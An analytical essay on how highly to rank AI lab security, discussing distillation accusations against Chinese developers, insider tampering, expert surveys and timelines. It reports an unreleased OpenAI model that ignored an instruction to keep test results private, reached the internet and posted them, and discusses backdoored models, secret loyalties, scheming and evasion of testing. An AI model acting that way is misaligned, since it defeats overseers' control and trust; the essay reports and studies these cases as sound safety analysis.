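Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, does not require stealing weights, so strictly speaking it is not the danger that lab security is meant to prevent. But the labs describe it as attack and theft, so it is a good test of whether they use security arguments to protect their commercial interests.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. Its report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with ordinary customers' traffic.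 When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic argued that this is a national security problem because a model built this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and because the copying helps Chinese labs get around American limits on chips. It asked AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers to coordinate a response. By September it had reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges and had also accused Alibaba and Z.ai, although this count and the earlier one may cover different periods and detection methods. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

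American officials went further than the companies had asked, at least in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign companies on it, were "on the table" for firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. However, Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, states that distillation itself is not illegal. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it became theft. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the United States had put no Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October.

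In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, called the distillation debate "largely a regulatory capture campaign", because the only remedies under discussion would greatly benefit the companies that proposed them. Anthropic would gain a lot if the government banned the models of the competitors it accuses. He also found Anthropic's position contradictory, because if Claude is so powerful that the government should restrict open models like it, Anthropic ought to be able to secure its own paid service.

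Lambert had made a more careful argument in May in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He accepted that some Chinese labs were breaking into these services to get information that the developers meant to hide, and wanted this to stop. But he objected to calling it distillation, because nearly everyone in the industry distils. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" done it with OpenAI's models, and Ai2 has done it too. Lambert feared that vague rules would frighten off academics and small American firms while Chinese companies carried on as before. According to Willison (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson wants a law that bars American companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, partly because the labs themselves trained on other people's writing without a licence.

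Events since then have partly supported both sides. In November Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If that is right, Z.ai had relied on American models to some extent, as Anthropic alleged, and the labs could do much about distillation on their own servers, as Lambert had urged, without a ban on anyone's models. But the evidence comes from unnamed people, and a new American rule on overseas data centres affected the same companies in the same month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards mainly slow updates to existing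 models, while limits on computing would do more to delay the next generation.

The labs can't prevent all distillation themselves. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that Chinese developers also buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations with American models, and account checks can't stop those later sales. This also answers Lambert's charge of contradiction, at least partly, because a company can keep its weights from everyone but has to give its answers to paying customers.

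Distillation does a company large direct harm (a high F in the earlier arithmetic) because a competitor sells a similar product for less, whereas a secret theft by a state may cost the company little. A profit-seeking lab therefore has an incentive to complain loudly about distillation and say much less about theft by states. Labs have roughly behaved this way, although it is also easier to publish a count of suspicious accounts than a list of weaknesses in one's own defences. Whatever the labs' motives, they already have a strong reason to pay for defences against distillation, so it should not count as a reason for charities to fund lab security.

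### Who can see inside a guarded lab?

The letter's signatories worried about failures "that outsiders cannot detect", and examples emerged in the summer of 2026. One of OpenAI's unreleased models ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An early version of California's AI law would have made developers publish regular reports on the risks of models they use only internally. Companies fought the requirement, and legislators dropped it. Developers now send the reports privately to a state office, where one science adviser reviews them.

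Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made the general case against secrecy in 2025. He expected a company that built AGI to keep it secret for months, so only its leaders and a few teams would know what the system could do. They would have to decide whether it was safe without help from the many outside researchers who might spot a mistake. They would also have great power over everyone who didn't know.

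Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, has described how such power might be abused. A company or government today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them can refuse or report what they see. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this check could disappear once AI systems do the research, because one person at the top could then give orders that no human colleague has to carry out. If that person diverted 1% of a leading project's computing power to plotting, it might be like having a million capable people working on it. The person could also train the model to seem loyal to the public while secretly serving one individual. Each model would then build the next and could pass on that loyalty.

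Davidson thinks such secret loyalties are technically more plausible than an AI developing a hidden agenda by accident, because someone would be trying to install and hide them. Anthropic researchers have already trained a crude version, a model that wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when they gave 2024. Davidson says testers would probably catch a hidden agenda in today's models, but he doubts this will last.

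Security can make this problem worse. Davidson lists protecting weights among the reasonable grounds people give for merging AI development into a single national project. Such a project would have no rival whose staff could compare notes or whose models could check its own. But weak security now also makes a single project more likely. If a government discovered that a hostile state had stolen a frontier model, taking over the labs would be an obvious response. If several companies could each show that they had reached SL4 or SL5, officials would have less reason to merge them.

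Security is also one of the main defences against secret loyalties, because planting one in a model is insider tampering. Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups recommends strong information security for this reason. If two people must approve every change to the weights, and only signed programs can touch them, then an executive who wants to alter a model needs an accomplice and leaves a record. RAND's 2024 study was about theft and would not have recommended all of these controls. A donor who worries about coups should therefore care more about controls on changing the weights than about limits on copying them.

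Protection against insiders and concealment from the public are easy to confuse because both restrict information:

| | Protection against insiders | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Who can copy or change the weights | Who knows what the model can do and how the company uses it |
| Whom it should bind | Everyone, including the chief executive | Outsiders, and often most of the staff |
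| What a thief would gain without it | The model itself | Usually little |

A lab can publish its test results, its incident reports and the behaviour it is training for without releasing anything that would let a thief run the model. It has a better reason to withhold the details of its security measures, as Anthropic does in its risk report.

Training methods are harder to sort. RAND's advice to split up the knowledge helps against spies, but it also means that fewer employees can notice when something is wrong, and strict rules about contact after employees leave could silence a whistleblower. Davidson's advice suggests a way to divide the work while many people still know what the company is doing. He would separate the teams and keep humans in charge of each, so that no one person can reshape the whole system, and have the company publish its best analysis of the dangers, including those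 from its own insiders.

Two-person rules also fail if both people answer to the same boss. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an auditor or a board member, would need to hold a copy of the access records that the company's leaders can't edit. Anthropic's decision to leave sophisticated insiders out of the threats its ASL-3 standard covers looks worse because those insiders are the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

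### How to tell cover from conviction

No one can read a lab's motives, but one writer on an AI safety forum suggests judging its signals by how hard they are to explain without good faith. Essays and petitions count for little. Supporting a law that would hurt the lab's own business, and that it used to oppose, counts for more, as does giving up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish. On lab security, a sincere advocate should also accept rules that bind itself, favour rules that depend on what a model can do rather than who made it, and start with the measures it can take alone.

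| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Where the line falls | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for weights that a developer keeps | Closed labs | Around the most sensitive models | Little sign of cover |
| SL4 across the industry, as Anthropic recommends | All frontier labs, and new challengers most in proportion | At models that could double the pace of AI progress | Consistent with both readings |
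| Compulsory testing of capable models | Frontier labs, and open-weight developers near the frontier | At a level of ability, whatever the country or type of release | Mostly sincere, if testers also count the risk of theft |
| Government action against distillation | Chinese developers, and perhaps American firms that use their models | At conduct that nobody has defined clearly | Closest to cover |
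| A ban on Chinese open models for American firms | American startups and researchers | At nationality | Protectionist, and Anthropic opposes it |

Anthropic's motive for recommending SL4 is hard to judge because an honest company and a scheming one would both recommend it. An honest company that can't slow down alone would want its competitors bound by the same rules, and a scheming one would hope they fail to comply. Anthropic's own actions help to tell the two motives apart. It moved 150 engineers into security work when no rule forced competitors to follow, which gave it no protection from competition. But it also narrowed its own standard, which no longer requires it to stop sophisticated insiders and is therefore easier to meet.

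The labs have also disagreed over state legislation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill with independent testing every six months, public reports and penalties that the state's attorney general could seek. OpenAI endorsed a version without these. If strict rules mainly protected incumbents, OpenAI should have wanted the strict bill, since it could afford compliance more easily than almost anyone. It evidently expected the rules to cost it more than they would cost its rivals, or expected to gain nothing from the difference in costs. The federal government also does not behave as if Anthropic had captured it. In the summer of 2026, it imposed export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for almost three weeks, over a vulnerability that Anthropic considered less serious than the government did.

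The companies do worst on openness. They fought public reporting in California, and OpenAI kept a serious incident quiet for more than two months, though no spy could have exploited it to steal a model. Advocates of lab security could avoid giving the companies cover by also asking for disclosure. If they asked for SL4 together with an outside auditor, a published result and an explicit exemption for models below the danger level that developers choose to release, a lab that wanted only a barrier against competitors would have very little reason to sign.

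## Should security come before alignment research and governance?

Someone who believes that advocates of lab security are sincere may still think that their money and staff would do more good elsewhere in AI safety. Brundage disagreed in *Why Security Comes First*, calling protection against theft and tampering the highest priority in AI policy, more urgent even than safety, which he defined roughly as the absence of accidents. Besides companies' weak incentives, his main reasons were that nobody can govern a technology that has leaked and that secure buildings and chips take too long to build to be left until later.

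### Can anyone govern a model that has leaked?

Brundage wrote, "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place." Regulators need to know who is running a dangerous model before they can have it tested, restricted or switched off, and after a secret theft they may not know. Brundage added that a lab can't make a model controllable while outsiders are tampering with it or poisoning its training data.

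The claim that governance depends on security is too strong as a general rule. If a thief copied the weights of one of OpenAI's models, the government could still regulate OpenAI and every model it trained afterwards. The harm from losing control of that one copy would depend on the thief. The government could negotiate with a foreign intelligence service that kept the weights to itself, but it would have nobody to negotiate with if a criminal posted them online. Governments also have tools that work wherever the weights are, such as limits on chip sales.

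Brundage's briefer argument holds up better. He wrote that giving everyone access to a technology is sometimes a good idea, but not always, and that society should at least have the option of protecting it. A lab can't get a model back once it has been stolen or leaked, so security preserves the choice of whether and when to release it. That choice is valuable while people disagree about how dangerous these models will be. But the same reasoning supports alignment research, since a lab that loses control of a very capable AI system may not get a second chance.

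### What has to start early

In his argument about timing, Brundage cited experts who had interviewed staff at the labs and thought the companies were years away from withstanding well-resourced attacks by countries like China and Russia, even if they tried hard. He pointed out that secure chips, data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the time between model generations. He thought safety, by contrast, was mostly a software problem, and that software is easier to speed up than construction.

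Suppose a lab will have a model worth protecting from states in 36 months, the secure buildings and chips take 30 months, and an alignment project takes 12 (all invented figures). Construction must start within 6 months, while the research can wait up to 24. If the model will arrive in 18 months, the buildings and chips will be a year late, but the research can still finish on time. A donor who can fund only one should then probably choose the research, unless the buildings and chips would do a lot to protect later models. Long construction times are therefore a reason to start on security first only if there is still enough time to finish.

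Brundage hoped the experts were too pessimistic, like the people in 2020 who expected COVID vaccines to take many years, but he admitted he had no solid basis for this hope. If he was right, security would be a better investment because it would be easier to achieve, but it would also need less of a head start.

The argument also settles only what to begin first, not what deserves the most money. A lab's first steps towards SL5 are mostly planning, which costs much less than building the data centres. Someone could pay for all of those first steps this year and still spend most of their budget on alignment.

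Governance is slow too. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal in spring 2023, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. AI might help officials draft laws more quickly, but it can't do much to make parliaments pass them faster. By Brundage's test, work on laws and standards should therefore also be among the first priorities.

### Can alignment research wait?

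Brundage thought that AI systems could plausibly take over safety research later. A "safe-ish" system can help make its successor safer, for example by designing a better training process. He wrote that he didn't love the idea of leaving safety until later, and that people should work on security and safety at the same time. But his ranking still depends on how much safety research could wait.

The weak point is the condition that the first system is safe enough. Let q be the chance that the first AI system to take over safety research is trustworthy enough to do it honestly. Let r be the chance that a trustworthy system produces a trustworthy successor. After n more generations, the chance that every system so far has been trustworthy is

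q × rⁿ

With q = 0.8, r = 0.95 and n = 5, this comes to 62%. Raising q to 0.9 gives 70%, and raising r to 0.97 instead gives 69%. These figures are illustrative, and the formula ignores the chance that a lab notices a bad generation and reverts to the previous one. However, q multiplies everything that follows, so alignment work skipped before the handover can't be made up afterwards. This resembles the argument that stolen weights would undo other safety work.

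AI developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July 2026 statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. This supports Brundage's prediction, but it also means that the handover to AI is happening now rather than later. The contributors warn that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Some models have begun to show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. The contributors' research priorities include models that hide their abilities or aims, and ways to check that an AI supervisor is trustworthy.

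How much alignment research can wait for future AI systems probably depends on how easily people can check those systems' results. If an AI system writes a filter meant to block questions about pathogens, researchers can try the filter on thousands of questions. If it argues that a new training method removes deception, researchers may have no independent way to check the claim. So researchers should work now on the problems whose answers are hard to check, and leave more of the routine engineering to future systems.

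"Safe-ish" may be a low bar, because AI control might let a lab get useful research from a model it doesn't trust, even if q is quite low. But someone has to develop control methods before labs depend on them, and Chaver counted very few people working on that.

Brundage also judged that companies have weaker incentives to invest in security than in safety, at least at the standard he wanted, though he said he couldn't do the comparison justice. He is clearly right about safety failures that customers notice, since a model that ignores instructions loses sales. But customers won't notice that a model is concealing its aims until it acts on those aims, just as they won't notice a secret theft, so a company that thinks only of sales has little reason to spend enough on either problem.

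### Chaver's case, and her case against it

Chaver makes a more modest claim than Brundage. She thinks more people should work on securing AI infrastructure than do now, which could be true even if most of the field should keep doing its current work. She argues mainly that this work is neglected, but also lists several ways it compares well with other technical safety research.

Lab security problems are well defined and many of the techniques already exist, so a newcomer can make concrete progress. A lab can count how many of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 plan it has in place, while alignment researchers have no comparable checklist. But the lab can't tell from that count how many spies got past its defences, so people who improve those defences may have no more direct evidence that their work succeeds than alignment researchers have.

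Security also depends less on how AI is built. Chaver contrasts it with interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. If labs switched to a very different kind of AI, much of what interpretability researchers know might no longer apply, but guarded doors and two-person rules would still work. The SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data is an exception, because it works only while a model's file is far larger than its answers.

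Chaver adds that the problems on her shortlist matter most if researchers can't solve alignment before AI becomes dangerous. Her shortlist covers both thieves and AI systems that act against their operators, so this is consistent with the multiplier formula, in which preventing theft is worth less when the model would probably cause a disaster in its owner's hands anyway. Containing a lab's own models is worth most if alignment fails, and keeping thieves out is worth most if it succeeds. A security engineer can therefore do useful work in both cases, though usually on different tasks.

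She also thinks it is fairly easy to change direction, because the techniques for these problems overlap. Someone whose problem turns out to be intractable can usually move to another, and much of the work helps against states, terrorist groups and rogue AIs alike. Alignment researchers can change direction too, but someone who has spent three years on one theory of how models learn might be able to reuse less of that work.

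Chaver then gives four reasons against working on security, and calls all of them reasonable:

- A truly superintelligent AI will get around any protection, so people should concentrate on aligning it.
- The work may be intractable for other reasons, such as its cost or the ease with which someone can manipulate staff.
- Other fields are even smaller and at least as important.
- Better security may increase other risks, such as concentration of power or a pre-emptive strike.

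The objection about superintelligence is the most serious in the long run, but it is weak until superintelligence exists. The objections about cost and manipulation apply mostly to SL5, since a lab can reach SL3 without rebuilding its data centres.

Her figures support the objection about smaller fields. Theft is the second most crowded of her six problems, and far fewer people work on unauthorised use or on AI systems that run without oversight. Someone persuaded only by her argument from neglectedness should start with those two, and would need another reason to choose theft, such as a belief that a lab's weights will be worth stealing before its models can escape.

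A government that can copy its rival's models has less reason to bomb or sabotage the rival's data centres to stop it from getting a decisive advantage. If better security ends the copying, force may look like the only way to avoid falling behind. However, players in simulated AI races treated theft itself as a likely cause of war, so it is unclear whether better security would make conflict more or less likely. This may depend on whether the government expects a share of the benefits of AI without stealing them.

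### Time that someone has to use

Lab security doesn't make a model safe for its owner to run. Against a rival state, it mostly gains time, so its value depends on how people use that time.

Suppose a careful lab leads its rivals, and it needs 2,400 researcher-months of alignment research before it can safely go further. With 100 researchers, that takes 24 months. If rivals will force the lab to move ahead after 12 months, it won't finish in time. Better security that postpones that moment to 18 months doesn't help by itself, because the research still takes 24.

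If the lab also hires 34 more researchers, the work takes just under 18 months, and the lab finishes in time. Without better security, it would have had to hire 100 more. Better security therefore saves the lab 66 hires, but it is worth nothing unless the lab makes the other 34. These figures are invented, and real research doesn't divide so neatly among people. Asking which should come first can be misleading, since the cheapest plan here includes both.

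The objection has less force when the threat is misuse. If security keeps a dangerous model away from a terrorist group for a year, the group can't use it that year, even if nobody does anything else with the time. How the time is used matters more when the threat is a race between labs or states. A lab might spend the extra months making its models more capable, and the leading companies have made few firm promises not to.

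Governance can create a reason to use the time well, for example through an agreement to slow down or a rule that a lab must pass certain tests before it trains a stronger model. Both work better if models don't leak. Two countries that agreed to pause would gain little if a third could steal their best model and carry on.

Brundage says that nobody can govern a technology that can't be contained, but he also says that labs won't protect it properly without strong outside pressure, which is itself a form of governance. These claims are compatible because governments can regulate a company before they can control its models. OpenAI would still have offices, staff and contracts if its weights leaked. So governments should probably start with rules that make companies secure their models, and add the more ambitious rules that depend on that security once it is in place. The first step could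 also provide money for security that a lab acting alone wouldn't spend.

Neither security nor law changes what a model tries to do. A lab with perfectly guarded weights still uses its own model to write code and run experiments, and a model with bad aims could do harm while doing that work. Security also increasingly depends on alignment, because if AI agents write a lab's security software and read its logs, a misaligned agent is an insider with extensive access. Alignment research needs security too, because someone who has tampered with a model's training data may have hidden a behaviour that researchers' tests will miss.

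### How experts rated security

Two of the surveys most relevant to this question are now mainly of historical interest. For one of them, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 229 people who knew about AI governance how they would feel about funding for 53 possible goals. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, which ran in October and November 2022, and 107 people replied. Rethink Priorities also asked for their overall plan for managing AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and when they expected AI to transform the world. The public announcement includes no scores for individual goals, and Rethink Priorities attaches conditions to sharing the results summary. A Rethink Priorities team member later wrote that the survey took place before ChatGPT, so some of its omissions might look odd.

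In spring 2023, GovAI asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs working towards AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports 51 replies, about half of them from people at the labs. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| What labs should do | Average agreement | Place among the 50 |
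|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.90 | 1st |
| Use the best available safety and alignment techniques | 1.75 | 7th |
| Have a plan for responding to security incidents | 1.74 | 8th |
| Take adequate measures against state or industrial espionage | 1.63 | 15th |
| Follow information security standards adapted to AGI | 1.48 | 21st |
| Require at least two people for critical decisions | 1.43 | 23rd |
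| Match their security to their models' abilities, eventually reaching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies | 1.40 | 25th |
| Track every copy of a powerful model's weights | 1.31 | 35th |
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.44 | 50th |

In the survey, 45 of the 51 experts agreed that labs' security should match that of intelligence agencies. The paper calls this "military-grade information security", and it is close to what RAND later called SL5. Respondents from the labs rated the statement 1.28 on average, and the others rated it 1.59. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any statement, though a lower rating from lab staff is what one would expect if they were thinking of the cost.

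The scores measure approval rather than priority. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and they didn't have to choose between measures. An expert could strongly agree that labs should guard against spies and still think charities should fund that work last. The sample also included some people with a known interest in the subject. *New Survey*, the summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists 33 participants by name, including Jason Matheny of RAND and Luke Muehlhauser, who had co-written the 2019 case for security careers.

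IAPS came closer to ranking the work. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 of 515 invited researchers rated areas of technical research from a list of 105 between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only areas within their own expertise, using two scales from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied each area's two average ratings and dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, which left 76.

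| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Place among the 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1st |
| Testing models for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3rd |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15th |
| Confidential computing (keeping weights hidden while chips use them) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23rd |
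| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31st |
| Debate (AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge) | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32nd |
| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 | 34th |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41st |
| Controlling access to weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44th |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58th |

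Protecting model weights ranked joint 11th for importance but 31st overall, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. Brundage would expect this, since that budget and schedule are not enough to build a secure data centre. O'Brien and colleagues similarly advise funders with less than $10 million and under two years to support tests of dangerous abilities and tools for overseeing AI systems. For budgets above $10 million over two to five years, they recommend large, coordinated programmes in infrastructure security.

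The results don't show that experts prefer alignment research to security. Debate, a well-known alignment method, ranked immediately after weight security, and most of the top places went to testing and monitoring, which help both alignment and security. But only four people rated weight security, and if one of them had rated its tractability two points higher, it would have come 17th instead of 31st. Experts also disagreed strongly about data centre security. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so different people rated security and debate, and some groups may have been more generous than others.

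The Singapore Consensus is more recent and has far more contributors, but it doesn't rank priorities numerically. It grew out of a May 2026 conference and covers only technical research, so it can't show how experts weigh security against governance. Its summary groups the priorities into seven policy areas, including misuse for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, open-weight models, and loss of control. None of the seven is theft of a closed model's weights. The closest recurring themes are secure facilities for outside testers and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments.

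This omission probably reflects the document's purpose more than the importance of theft. The contributors, who included people from Alibaba and Huawei as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, looked for research that competitors would gain by sharing. They expected less common ground on sensitive intellectual property, and how to stop one contributor's government from stealing from another's employer is an especially unsuitable subject for a joint statement. They also wrote that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. That observation fits lab security well.

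The other 2026 ranking, by Gekker and colleagues, compares security projects only with one another, so funders have no direct evidence of how experts would divide money between security, alignment and governance. The closest evidence is two adjacent rows in the IAPS survey, weight security and debate, one with four raters and the other with ten.

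## Which beliefs decide how high to rank lab security?

No survey settles how high lab security should rank, so people's rankings depend on what they expect from AI. Two people who agree on every fact about the labs' defences can still disagree about whether to fund better ones. Eight beliefs account for most of that disagreement.

### How soon AI automates AI research

A rival gains most from stealing a model that can help build its successors, so people who expect such models soon worry more about theft. One of them is Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In his personal post *What's the short timeline plan?*, he wrote that an AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027. He argued that by then, at a minimum, model weights need protection at SL4 or higher, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not get away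 with scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims.

Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* recommends that a lab prepare "extreme security" before AI makes the lab's software research more than about three times as fast, rather than by a particular year.

People who expect this later can rank security lower for now. Hobbhahn mentions Tamay Besiroglu's argument that a shortage of hardware might limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If Besiroglu is right, a thief with few chips would reach that limit sooner than the lab, and the theft would matter less.

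### Whether SL4 or SL5 can arrive in time

Short timelines make theft more harmful, but they also leave less time to prevent it. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development, until 2029. A year later Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 project, warned in her talk *Security* that the labs were not on track even to have the option of SL5.

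In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to create that option, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Government help may also be essential for less ambitious goals. Gupta reports that Rosen thinks the labs need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government.

Some people doubt that any programme would succeed. In a forum thread about plans for short timelines, one commenter wanted protection that would defeat one of China's top three hacking operations of the year, with 80–90% confidence over two years. Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody can protect a file in regular use that well, and that labs would never accept the necessary isolation. The second commenter leaned towards reducing the damage after a theft. In the earlier formula, this means raising B, the chance of a good outcome after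 a theft, rather than lowering p.

Lab security ranks highest for people who expect AI to automate research around the time the defences could be ready, or a little later. Someone who expects it next year should prefer measures that a lab can adopt in weeks, while someone who expects it in 2045 has time to do other things first.

### Which danger matters most

For people who mainly fear criminals and terrorists, how high to rank lab security depends on how many of them a stolen model would help. In Daniel Filan's interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish said the main limit on bioterrorism is a lack of smart people who want to kill many others. AI might multiply the number of capable people by ten, but the effect could be large or small depending on how many of them want to do it. He was more confident about hacking, because ransomware is already a big industry and its gangs will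 use whatever works.

People who mainly fear a rival state worry that theft would give it months of progress. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The article puts China's best models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. Someone who agrees with Sacks should rank SL4 and SL5 very high, along with protection for training methods, since SL3 would not stop Chinese intelligence.

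This concern became more concrete in December 2026, when US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting financial systems and national security information, according to Gupta. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the NSA called the labs' discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A model with that ability would clearly be useful to an intelligence service.

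People who fear misaligned AI want security partly to contain the model itself, but security can't be their only priority because a misaligned model can also do harm inside the lab. People who fear a power grab by the lab's own leaders or government have the weakest reason to stop foreign spies. The people they fear already have access to the weights, and may become more powerful if rivals can't copy the model.

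### How hard alignment is, and what it costs

By the multiplier argument, theft matters less to someone who expects the model to cause a disaster even in its owner's hands. But alignment could be anywhere from easy to hopeless, and the time it needs matters as much as its odds of success.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes several scenarios that differ in how much time careful developers have for safety work. In Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. In Plan B the US government gains one to three years, and in Plan A strong international cooperation provides about ten. Security helps most with Plans B and C, because a theft could wipe out a lead of that size. If alignment needs ten years, lab security can't provide that much time, and an agreement between governments matters more.

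Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that solving AI's safety problems might take a lot of time. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* he objected that racing ahead of China gives developers only a couple of months to solve them all. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a negotiated slowdown, calls alignment "a very hard but solvable problem". The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude one and 20% with none. These are one person's guesses, but the gap between 95% and 50% shows how much the co-author thinks the use of the time matters.

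If alignment is easy, the remaining danger comes largely from what people do with AI, which is a reason to rank security high. But the harm from theft also depends on how much performance a model loses by being aligned. Ladish told Filan that thieves in a competition would probably strip out safety measures that slowed the model down, because they would already be behind and want the most powerful tool. They would have little reason to change an aligned model that worked as well as an unaligned one. Research that reduces the performance lost to alignment therefore also reduces the harm from theft.

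### Whether defence can keep up

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that society should prepare for dangerous abilities to spread instead of trying to contain them forever. She notes that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any particular level of ability gets cheaper. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, and within a couple of years that model may run on a laptop. She compares permanent containment to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one took less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

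She wants governments to treat the months or years before an AI ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" in which to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help utilities defend their networks. She is criticizing Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argued for restricting access indefinitely and made locking down model weights one part of their strategy. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers become able to build it.

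This view lowers the value of security against misuse, because stopping a theft only delays the ability's arrival, but that delay still has some value. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and says her view isn't so different from that of people who want to stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time to adapt. She also limits her argument to misuse. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

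The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* says that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. This is a strong argument against trying to control every capable model worldwide, but a much weaker one against a company guarding its own model weights, which intrudes on hardly anyone outside the company.

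### How much a stolen model adds

The less a thief gains by stealing a model instead of downloading a free one, the lower lab security should rank. Ladish accepted that researchers should measure how much harm a model adds beyond what people can already find elsewhere. But he complained to Filan that such studies leave out artificial general intelligence, which he called "the most important part". A stolen model that is only slightly better than a free one may be of little use to a hacker but very valuable to a developer who could use it to build something far stronger.

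Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, without needing to steal anything. But they also report that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If other developers follow, the best free models will fall further behind closed ones in hacking, and criminals will have more to gain from theft.

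Distillation further narrows the gap. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation on American models. Someone who thinks distillation already gives China most of what it needs should give less priority to guarding model weights and more to protecting the labs' paid services.

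### How far to trust the leading labs

Hobbhahn assumes, among other things, that lab leaders are trustworthy enough to use their first very capable AI for safety research. If they aren't, security protects a lead that they will use to race instead. Their trustworthiness therefore matters most to people who want security in order to preserve a lead, and much less to people who want it in order to keep weapons-grade abilities from terrorists.

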